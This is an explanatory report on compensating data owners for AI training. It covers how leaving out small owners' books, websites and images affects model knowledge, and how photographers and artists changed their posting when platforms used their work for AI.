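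When people could contribute many records, as with Yelp and Amazon reviews, the most prolific reviewers received most of the money. Adding a constant to each review's value left payments almost as unequal as a flat fee per review. But adding up each person's values before converting them to payments reduced the Gini index to 1.6 or less. In a pool, valuing works individually could therefore favour large holders far more than valuing each holder's whole collection, even with the same estimates.

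These were simple classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to generative AI. Payments can also change who takes part, and in the economic models, Shapley payments may have no stable outcome. But Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that Shapley payments still produce a collection worth, on average, at least about half as much as the best one the budget could buy, if people adjust their choices sensibly over many rounds and their costs are small compared with the budget.

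### Valuing groups instead of individuals

Vincent and Hecht conclude that pools should assign values to groups of contributors. Their experiments on artificial data show how arbitrary the values of individual examples can be. When they gave most weight to what an example added to a small training set, the most valuable example raised accuracy by 7.34 percentage points. When they gave most weight to larger sets of up to 200 examples, the highest value was 0.7 points.

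Values shrink further in a collection of billions of works, and the differences between individuals may stop mattering. Vincent and Hecht cite a mathematical result that an equal split approximates the Shapley value fairly well for training methods whose results barely change when any one example is removed. For someone who wrote a few forum posts, a flat payment per post might be about as accurate as an elaborate valuation and would be much cheaper.

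Valuing groups of contributors is more practical than valuing individuals, because ten groups require at most 1,024 training runs, however many members they have. A group is also large enough for its effect on the model to stand out from the noise. A society of minority-language writers, for example, could have a measurable value even if no single member did.

The group still has to divide its money. Suppose B were five writers with one document each. Together they would earn $10, or $2 each if they split it equally. None of them would be paid if the pool applied its $5 minimum to each writer, but all five could be paid if it applied the minimum to the group. A group that carried small balances forward could send each writer $6 after the third payout.

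## What happens to models when data is left out

A language model's scores on general tests barely changed when researchers left some websites out of its training data. But leaving out a little-known book seems to keep larger models from learning some details. The experiments removed sites that had opted out, pirated books or text without an open licence. None removed only small owners' work, so they test the effect of a payment minimum indirectly.

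### Four ways to measure diversity

A model's knowledge can become narrower in several ways, and an average test score can hide all of them.

| What a model might lose | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|
| Facts about rare subjects | Questions whose answers appear in few sources |
| Languages and dialects | The same test in each language, or each language's share of the training text |
| Genres | The share of training documents on each topic and in each format |
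| Variety of output | How much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another |

Most general tests consist of multiple-choice questions about school subjects and common sense, so a model that could not answer questions about Faroese fishing boats would not score any lower on them.

The missing 14% of works in the earlier worked example would matter less if they were a random selection, because a fact that appeared in several places would nearly always survive:

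| Works containing the fact | Chance that all of them are missing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.005% |

But a minimum removes works from small sites rather than at random. If only small sites cover a village's history, the developer misses all of them, however many there are, even though overall coverage is still 86%.

### How web text is spread across sites

Text from the open web comes from millions of sites. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) counted 15.9 million web domains in C4, 33.2 million in RefinedWeb and 45.2 million in Dolma, three public collections of training text. The most common domain in C4, Google's patent site, supplies less than 0.05% of it, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

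More specialised collections depend on fewer sources. The scientific paper archive arXiv supplies more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama, another public collection. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic sites, half the text from web pages comes from 37 hosts. One host supplies 9.3% of that text but 0.09% of the documents, so a pool divided by number of words would pay its owner about 100 times as much as one divided by number of documents.

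Images are concentrated in fewer web domains than the text in C4. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. In the English-language samples they examined, 50 domains supplied about 45% of the images.

Counting by domain can make ownership look more concentrated than it is, because one domain may host work from many owners. The largest source of images in the English part of the LAION dataset, at more than 6%, is an address belonging to Shopify, which stores product photos for many separate shops. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, which hosts many different people's blogs, among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Counting by domain can also make ownership look less concentrated than it is, because one publisher may own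 hundreds of sites.

Large and small sites also contain different kinds of material. Longpre and colleagues compared nearly 4,000 of the largest domains with a random sample of others. News sites, encyclopedias and social media were more common among the largest, while the random sample had more blogs, online shops and organisations' websites. Losing the smaller sites would change the mix of genres, but much of the lost material may not be rare knowledge, since many online shops describe the same products.

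### What models learned from pirated books

The best evidence about little-known works comes from Books3, the pirated e-book collection in Pasquale and Sun's levy example. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested whether its contents affected what commercial AI models learned.

Researchers assembled 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. From each book they took about 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, such as a character or a city. They hid the name and asked six models to fill it in, without telling them which book the passage came from. The models' average scores ranged from 4% to 16%, compared with about 0% for people on similar tests.

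Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Popular books might be more likely both to be in the collection and to appear in reviews and quotations elsewhere, so a model could learn a lot about them without being trained on the books themselves.

Jia and Nagaraj therefore looked for something that affected whether a book was in Books3 but had nothing to do with how well a model could learn it, and chose the book's year of publication. The person who compiled Books3 took the books from a pirate library that had been especially active in certain years, so a book from 2018 was much more likely to be included than one from 2022. Jia and Nagaraj used each year's share of Books3 to predict whether a book was in the collection, then measured how much the models' scores rose with that prediction. Economists call this an instrumental variable method.

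| Model | Average score | Estimated gain from Books3 | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 point | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | None detectable |

Even the largest gain is fewer than three extra correct names per 100 passages. The percentage increases look bigger because the models got so few names right to begin with.

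Jia and Nagaraj also divided the books into four groups by their number of Goodreads reviews. The gains were larger for less popular books. They reason that a model can learn about a famous novel from summaries and reviews, while the text of an obscure novel may be the model's only source.

For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. Training on a whole book seems unlikely to reduce a model's knowledge of it, so this result may reflect a remaining flaw in the method. Publication year could also affect the scores in other ways, for example because a book from 2022 had less time to attract online discussion before developers collected their training data. Adjusting for the number of reviews and ratings barely changed the overall estimates, but Goodreads reviews are only a rough measure of how much has been written about a book.

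Another problem could make the measured gains too small. Jia and Nagaraj took the full texts for their test from Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries in the Anthropic case. If a developer had trained a model on that library, its training data would also have included the books that were supposed to be missing.

### What the Books3 result can support

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects to calling these gains better "performance". Other researchers had already used the same test, which asks a model to supply hidden names, to detect which books a model had memorised. A model could do well on it and still be bad at summarising, translating or following instructions.

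This is a good objection to any claim that Books3 made GPT models 21–23% better in general. The objection matters less for rare knowledge, because a model can answer questions about an obscure work only if it has kept some of that work's details. But the test covers just one kind of detail, and few users need the name of a minor character.

All six models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the experiment can't show how much current models depend on any particular collection of books.

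An obscure book may belong to a large publisher. Books3 included more than 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House and its imprints. If AI developers paid extra for little-known books, large publishers could collect much of the money. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that their results support more bargaining power for providers of unique content, but large publishers can own a great deal of that content.

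### When websites opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what happens when a developer respects websites' instructions to AI crawlers. They trained one model on all of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and another on the same collection without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025.

Leaving out those sites removed 8% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The training data for a third model also left out the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4%.

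| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5 |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6 |

The model trained without opted-out data probably scored slightly higher by chance. Its lead comes entirely from one test, on working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 and the other model scored 52.2. Without that test, it would have been only about 0.3 points behind.

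The loss was greater for specialist knowledge. The model trained without opted-out data was noticeably worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and rejecting false claims written to mislead AI models. Fan and colleagues think this is because scientific and medical sites contain many tables, while news articles help models reject false claims.

They then took models trained on the permitted pages and continued the training with some of the excluded pages added back. News, mathematics and science pages made no clear difference. Medical pages did, but only in the model that had trained for longer:

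| Total training | Test | Permitted pages only | With excluded medical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | Biomedical research | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| 100 billion tokens | Public health and science | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Public health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 |

News may matter so little because other sites repeat it. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a New York Times article. After the filter removed sites that had opted out, 0.267% still did, often because other sites had republished the newspaper's text.

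Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about details in New York Times articles. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without opted-out data answered 27.5%. This would fit with models learning fewer details when articles are left out, but the difference is only 14 questions and could be due to chance.

This study is hard to apply to small owners mainly because opt-outs come disproportionately from large sites. In April 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that sites completely blocking at least one AI organisation's crawler held 20–33% of the text from the largest domains, but only 5–7% of the text overall. In the Swiss experiment, the filter reduced the share of news articles and increased the share of personal blogs.

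The experiment therefore mostly removed large publishers and kept small ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the many smaller publishers made up for the missing large ones. If they are right, the result offers no reassurance about a licensing market that keeps large publishers and leaves out small ones.

### Images with a clear licence

Requiring permission in advance would remove far more data than opt-outs do. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) found that fewer than 0.01% of the about 5 billion images listed in LAION-5B were clearly licensed for unrestricted use, so fewer than 500,000 would remain.

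The remaining images would also be unrepresentative. In an earlier description of the project, *Licensing, Copyright and AI Training Data* (2024), the same researchers planned to compare the content of images with permissive licences or identifiable owners to that of the whole dataset. They found that selecting images by licence introduced severe bias, and that an opt-out system could distort the data less.

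A strict permission rule would exclude some works only because they lack licence information. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1 in 1,000 entries in LAION-5B include this information. A photographer may be happy for anyone to use a picture but never have attached a licence to the file, and a developer following the rule would leave that picture out.

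Few individual artists opted out of LAION-5B when the start-up Spawning collected requests. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that individuals removed about 40,000 images through Spawning's search tool, or about 0.05% of all requests. More than 79 million requests came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as Shutterstock. But ArtStation displays artists' portfolios, so the platforms' requests probably covered many small owners' work.

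The 80 million images artists removed were only about 3% of those used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Many more owners may object than that figure suggests. Lee and colleagues found that 60% of the images from CommonPool's 50 largest English-language sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Respecting the terms of those 50 sites alone would remove about 27% of the English-language images the researchers examined.

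A platform may not own the pictures it hosts, so its terms can also remove work whose creators would have agreed to let it be used. None of these audits involved training an image generator on the reduced data, so they show how the available pictures would change, but not how different the generated pictures would look.

### Models trained only on permitted text

Developers can build useful language models from public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection from 30 sources and two models trained on it, each with 7 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size and training compute. The Llama models date from 2023, so matching them is a low standard for a model in 2026.

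In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They trained models of the same design, with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from one of nine collections. The table shows average scores for models trained on four of these collections on 11 tests, mostly of English understanding.

| Collection | Material | Average score out of 100 |
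|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages with mixed or unspecified licences | 57 |
| MixtureVitae | Permissively licensed text and a large amount of synthetic text | 56 |
| Comma | Human-written text from the Common Pile | 50 |
| Common Corpus | Permissively licensed text, English part only | 47 |

MixtureVitae almost matched FineWeb-Edu because it did much better on two tests that favour models trained on instructions and worked reasoning. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led 64 to 59. Comma scored 14 points lower than FineWeb-Edu on both a test of easy school science questions and a test about what is likely to happen next in everyday situations.

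These tests don't concern rare subjects, so we can't infer from the gaps whether openly licensed collections lack rare facts. Ordinary web pages may simply contain more of the kind of knowledge the tests measure. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone doesn't predict a collection's performance, because the mix of material and the filtering also matter.

Training only on openly licensed text also excludes more than a payment minimum would. It leaves out both the New York Times and an unknown blogger, unless they have released their work under an open licence. A licensed market with a minimum would leave out only the blogger, so its models should lose less performance on general tests, though they could still lack information that only the blogger had published.

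Less permitted text is available in other languages than in English. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, which is below the 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives as the typical range for training a language model. Smaller languages presumably have much less. GPT-NL's weak early results in Dutch are consistent with a shortage of text but don't prove that it was the cause.

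English text can make up for some of the shortage. Nezhurina and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on English did better than EuroLLM, a multilingual model of about the same size, on translated general knowledge questions in several languages. The English-based model may have transferred what it learned in English, or its training data may have contained more non-English text than the developers intended.

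Translated test questions usually cover subjects that English speakers also write about. A model could answer a physics question translated into Danish but be unable to answer one about a council election in Jutland. To measure the loss of such local information, researchers would need questions written by people who live there.

### Rare facts and the size of the model

Larger models appear to remember more details from rarely repeated sources. Books3 made no detectable difference to the Llama model with 8 billion parameters but did help the one with 70 billion. On the New York Times questions, models in the Qwen2.5 family did better as their size increased:

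| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 30.7% |
| 3 billion | 31.3% |
| 7 billion | 36.4% |

The opt-out experiment used models with only 1.5 billion parameters, so it may underestimate what a much larger commercial model would lose. A model that can't retain a rare fact doesn't lose it when a developer removes the source. The medical pages also helped only the model that had already trained for longer. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the loss grows with model size.

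Larger models might also cope better with missing sources if they can learn a fact from a single mention elsewhere. They could then still learn about a news story that ten other sites had copied, but not a family recipe that appeared only on a page the developer had left out.

Small experiments can also mislead developers about which collection is best. In the comparison of nine collections, MixtureVitae ranked eighth for models with 0.13 billion parameters but fourth for models with 1.7 billion. Removing small owners' work could therefore look harmless in a small trial but still affect the performance of a commercial model.

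### Does mainstream training data produce mainstream output?

Senftleben argues in Wolters Kluwer's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* that developers who license mainly large catalogues will build models that learn mostly from mainstream works and marginalise niche works and opinions in their output. People who grow up with AI may then base their own art on that narrower output.

Existing deals support the first part of this argument, since most of the known sellers are large. But large catalogues such as Penguin Random House's and Reddit's also contain a lot of niche work, and small owners don't always produce unusual work. Many small recipe sites, for example, publish similar pancake recipes.

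The evidence that models would then know less about niche subjects is moderate. Books3 seems to have improved recall most for less popular books, and the medical results show that scores in a specialist field can fall while general scores stay the same. However, models kept nearly all of their general knowledge when publishers' content was left out, apparently because other sites had much of the same information.

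There is much less evidence about how varied models' output is. None of these experiments had models write many stories or draw many pictures and then measured how similar the results were. A model might have learned thousands of folk tales and still write a very ordinary one unless a user asked for something else. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers also shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, so bland output doesn't prove that the training data was narrow.

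Researchers could test Senftleben's concern directly by training one model without the smallest owners' work and another with the same amount of text removed at random. They could then compare the models' answers about rare subjects and the variety of their stories. If the two models did equally well, the concern would look much weaker. If the model trained without the smallest owners' work did worse, the loss would come from whose work was missing and not just from having less data.

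### What filters already remove

Many small sites never reach a model's training data, even without a payment rule. Common Crawl, which supplies much of the web text for language models, fetches 2–3 billion pages a month. It limits how many pages it takes from each site and ranks sites partly by links from other sites (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*). Later processing steps cannot restore pages that the crawler never fetched.

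Paris and colleagues model the archive as a stable core of well-linked sites surrounded by others that come and go. The archive also contains far more English than any other language. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that English makes up nearly half of a typical month's pages and that the archive leaves out pages that require a login. A small minority-language site with few inbound links is therefore at a disadvantage before anyone discusses a licence.

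Developers then filter the crawl for quality, and different filters select different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared two widely used collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and found that only 368 domains were among the top 1,000 in both. Even a prominent site's share of the training data can therefore depend heavily on which filter a developer uses.

Filtering can improve test scores while reducing variety. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that text from Common Crawl used a wider range of words than the other training collections it examined and was the most similar to the test texts. Models trained on it still didn't score well. A developer that cares mainly about those scores has little reason to keep the widest possible range of sites.

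A payment minimum changes what a model learns only if the minimum removes work that the training data filters would have kept. If the crawler never visits a blog, a minimum affects neither the model nor the blogger's chance of being paid for training.

### Replacing what is missing

When one source is left out, a model may still learn its facts from other sources that repeat them, but this protects widely reported facts much better than local ones. A national newspaper's scoop may appear on dozens of other sites by the next morning, but a parish newsletter's account of a flood may never appear anywhere else.

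Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text or images generated by an AI model. MixtureVitae's results suggest that this data can help a model learn to reason and answer questions. But Cooper and colleagues warn that synthetic data depends on the quality of the real data behind it and cannot produce anything truly new. Repeatedly training on AI output can also make models worse. Synthetic data can provide more lessons on a subject like fractions, but it can't replace the parish newsletter's account if the model generating the data has never seen it.

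Retrieval is more promising for rare facts, because it can supply a page the model never trained on. This works only if the owner allows access and the search system finds the page. An owner who blocks all AI crawlers would prevent both training and retrieval.

Retrieval is probably less useful for languages and styles than for facts. One page in a dialect may contain the answer to a question, but a model would need many more examples to write well in the dialect.

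## How creators respond when AI uses their work

Creators can shrink the supply of training data by removing work or posting less of it. On three art and photography sites that researchers studied, people posted 15–45% less after the site released their work for AI training or launched an AI image generator. Those who also used Instagram kept posting there as before, so most of them probably hadn't stopped making pictures. None of these studies tested whether payment would have changed anyone's mind.

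### A photo site that released a training dataset

Photographers on Unsplash give their pictures away, so the site shows how people react when AI training costs them no income. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of its roughly six million images for AI development. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the release with others whose pictures were eligible but not included. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the photographers with pictures in it uploaded 37–40% fewer new pictures and were more likely to leave the site.

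Competition from AI can't explain the early part of this decline, because image generators became widely available only in 2022. The gap between the groups grew after August 2022, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. Both groups faced the same competition by then, so the extra decline more likely reflects growing awareness of what a training dataset is for, although nobody asked the photographers for their reasons.

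Photographers with pictures in the release were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its images. Some may have joined for the protection and others for the income.

The release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4% over three years and increased repetition by 2.5%. Both changes were much smaller than the fall in uploads by the affected photographers, presumably because most contributors had no pictures in the release.

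Peukert's simulation for the European Parliament assumes a smaller fall, of about 21%. If every creator reacted as strongly as the photographers in the release, the same formula would put the loss in AI's value at about 23%, roughly twice the simulation's figure. That is probably too high, because Unsplash told its users about the dataset, but most people whose work AI developers copy from the web never find out.

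### Two art sites that added image generators

DeviantArt, one of the largest sites for sharing art, launched an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022 and by default made all the art on the site available for training. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls that an image generator can't produce. No one in either group used AI in their own work. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works relative to the craft artists. They had averaged about 1.4 works a month, so this is roughly one fewer work every three months.

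The size of the fall is uncertain. Lin's other estimates range from 10% to 19%, and some could be due to chance. The craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, which makes the digital artists' fall look larger. But Lin collected the data ten months later, so it missed artists who had already deleted their accounts.

Lin also tracked 1,467 of the artists on Instagram and found no clear change there. The artists seem to have withheld pictures from DeviantArt in particular. Their total output may not have fallen, but a developer that relied on DeviantArt would have had fewer new human-made pictures to train on.

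DeviantArt reversed its default after two days and required artists to opt in before their work could be used. Many artists remained suspicious, and digital artists continued to post less. A right to refuse may therefore do little to bring people back once they distrust a site.

Events on Lofter, a Chinese site for art and writing, support this. In March 2023 Lofter launched an image generator for profile pictures. It said it had not trained the tool on users' work, and took it offline two days later. Huang, Fu and Ghose studied the effect in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. Every user saw the launch at the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared each month's newcomers with people who had joined three to seven months earlier, at the same length of membership.

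Activity on Lofter fell by more than 15% and stayed lower for at least six months, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). Using another method, which directly estimates the change in the number of works, the researchers put the fall at about 45% in the second and third months. Only 7% of the complaints they analysed concerned the tool itself. Creators mostly worried that AI would replace them, that its pictures were bad, and that it infringed copyright.

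Another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned AI-made pictures in February 2023, and its users began posting slightly more. The Marketing Science Institute reports that the increase lasted about two months, but a longer analysis by the researchers found it lasted at least six. The ban didn't provide any payment or stop outside developers from copying pictures. Artists may have posted more because they felt the site valued their work.

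### Competition from AI images

Some creators stop contributing because AI takes their customers, which can happen even if nobody trained a model on their pictures. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock image site that began accepting AI-made pictures in December 2022 but, for legal reasons, kept them out of topics that involve brand names. They compared the open topics with the protected ones and found that the number of artists selling pictures made without AI fell by about 23% in the open topics.

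Objections to AI training should have affected both groups of topics equally, so the 23% mainly measures the effect of competition. It may overstate how many artists gave up, because some could have moved from open topics to protected ones.

Buyers benefited in some ways. Total image sales rose by 39%, and the variety of new pictures rose by 28–35%. But in niche topics, production switched almost completely to AI. A developer looking for new, real photographs of an unusual subject would find fewer of them, even though the site had more pictures overall.

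Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that uploads to Pixiv, a site for illustrators, fell after an AI launch. The drop was largest among people who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon. These illustrators began to draw a wider range of characters and avoided tags popular with AI users, so competition may sometimes make the remaining human work more varied.

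AI does not always reduce creators' output. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined a Chinese site where customers commission art. After an image generator leaked, average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and established creators kept most of the market. On DeviantArt, established artists who took up AI posted 55–60% more. This adds to the pictures available for training, but many of the new ones are AI output.

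Paying creators for training data doesn't bring back lost customers. In the model by Luo and colleagues, payment can even make creators lose customers faster while keeping them supplying data.

### Professionals and occasional contributors

Most of these researchers checked whether some contributors cut back more than others.

| Site | People studied | Who cut back more |
|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | Photographers with eligible pictures | Professionals, and people with more pictures in the release |
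| DeviantArt | Artists whose work the site had featured | No clear difference by how popular their earlier work was |
| Lofter | Visual artists of all levels | Popular artists, people who also posted elsewhere, and critics of AI |
| Stock image site | Artists selling pictures made without AI | Artists in non-human subjects, such as landscapes or objects |

Professionals have more to lose from AI, and popular artists have an audience that will follow them to another site. If payment persuades people to stay, a minimum threshold that favours popular creators would send the money to those most likely to leave. That might maintain the number of new works, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve the rarest ones.

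Ordinary contributors reacted too. When Huang, Fu and Ghose removed the most productive 1% of Lofter's users from the data, the estimated fall barely changed. Most of the remaining users posted little or nothing in a typical month.

The artists who left the stock image site may have been mostly small sellers. The number of artists fell by 23%, but Goldberg and Lam's figures imply that the number of new pictures made without AI fell by only about 13%. Either the artists who left had uploaded less than average, or those who stayed began to upload more. Goldberg and Lam also found that the quality of the remaining artists' pictures rose, and infer that weaker artists were leaving.

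None of this identifies the people whose work matters most for rare knowledge. A photographer with twelve pictures of a vanished dialect theatre would count as an occasional contributor, as would one with twelve pictures of coffee cups.

### Why few people opt out

When the music library AudioSparx let its musicians opt out of training for Stability AI's music generator, about 10% did so. In the LAION research that Peukert used, only about 7 in 10,000 people opted in when nobody was paying. The groups differ, but both figures suggest that most people leave the default setting alone, whatever it is, so doing nothing is weak evidence of either agreement or refusal.

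Some creators never see the opt-out notice or don't understand what training involves. Others object but don't think a form is worth their time. If a musician must spend half an hour listing recordings to opt out, and believes other companies have already copied them, doing nothing is sensible even if the musician strongly dislikes AI. Opt-outs come disproportionately from large rights holders, who can exclude thousands of works with a single request.

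A site could test whether a low opt-out rate for AI training reflects consent or inertia by randomly assigning half its users to an opt-in system and the other half to an opt-out system. If 10% of the opt-out group opted out and 90% of the opt-in group opted in, the low opt-out rate would be good evidence of consent. If only 1% opted in, most people in both groups would have done nothing.

### What photographers say about licensing

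Surveys reach people who never fill in an opt-out form, but they record what people say, not what they do. In January 2026 the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, surveyed its members about copyright and AI. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that 90% refuse to license their work for AI.

Members also said they had taken pictures offline. The average number of pictures visible on a member's website fell from 14,000 to 9,000 in a year, a drop of about 36%, although PhotoWorkout reports 46%. The Association attributes the drop to fear of scraping. Different members may have answered each year, which could explain part of the drop.

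These photographers are professionals who make their living selling licences, and the organisation that surveyed them represents their interests. Hobbyists might answer differently. Authors in the informal Spanish survey that Aggarwal describes also preferred exclusion to payment, so this attitude isn't unique to photographers.

Peukert's simulation assumes nearly the opposite, that a modest royalty would persuade almost every owner to take part. Both could be right if most photographers would accept a high enough price. A refusal rate can't settle this, because people may refuse on principle or because they expect an insultingly low offer. A survey would have to name specific sums, such as $5, $50 and $500 a year, and record how many people accepted each.

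### Whether a few dollars could change behaviour

At the prices AI developers have paid so far, 500 stock images bring in $20 at most. Captioning and uploading them at two minutes each would take a photographer almost 17 hours, which works out to about a dollar an hour at best. That is too little to make anyone take up photography, but someone who has already uploaded the pictures might leave them up for $15, since that takes no effort.

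The closest evidence on what a payment minimum does to output comes from YouTube, which shares advertising money with creators in its partner programme. After advertisers boycotted the site in 2017, YouTube tightened the programme's entry rules, including by setting a minimum number of subscribers, and removed existing partners who fell short. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compared German channels just below the new minimum with channels just above it. These channels were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them probably came from being removed from the programme.

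The creators who lost access uploaded less often, and their videos were lower in quality and less varied. This is stronger evidence of harm than anything yet found for Spotify's minimum. However, Abou El-Komboz and colleagues conclude that lost income can't fully explain why some types of creator reacted more than others. They attribute part of the reaction to lost status and creators' attachment to the site.

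YouTube also took away something these creators already had, whereas a new AI pool with a minimum would exclude people who had never received anything from it. People tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a missed gain, so the YouTube result applies best to a pool that pays everyone at first and introduces a minimum later.

Larger sums do seem to affect artistic work. Lin cites Giorcelli and Moser, who found that composers wrote more and better operas in the parts of Italy where Napoleon's campaigns had introduced copyright. But Waldfogel found no significant change in the quality of new recorded music after the file-sharing service Napster appeared, even though other researchers found that piracy reduced sales. In both cases the money at stake was a large part of a professional's income, so we can infer little from either result about the effect of an extra $14 a year.

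Small payments have had mixed effects on people who write online for reasons other than money. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues review several experiments and field studies of online reviews. In one, payments slightly increased the number of reviews, while in another they attracted new reviewers but led existing ones to write less. In a third, payment discouraged people with many social connections on the site and encouraged everyone else. Recognition can motivate people when money doesn't. On Wikipedia, for example, awards made newcomers more likely to stay.

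A pool that sends a volunteer $3 could therefore do more harm than one that sends a thank-you note. Payment could also change what people make. Bloggers who began to earn a share of advertising revenue improved their posts but moved towards popular topics. An AI pool that paid creators according to how often their work was retrieved would offer a similar incentive.

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, is more hopeful about unpaid contributors. In this model, people write for a shared resource because they want it to be good, though each would rather others did the work. An AI trained on their writing can produce similar contributions, which gives people more reason to make the ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. On a programming forum, for instance, AI could answer routine questions while volunteers worked on hard ones.

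The result depends on volunteers still wanting to help after AI has used their work. Many of Unsplash's photographers, who were also volunteers, uploaded less afterward.
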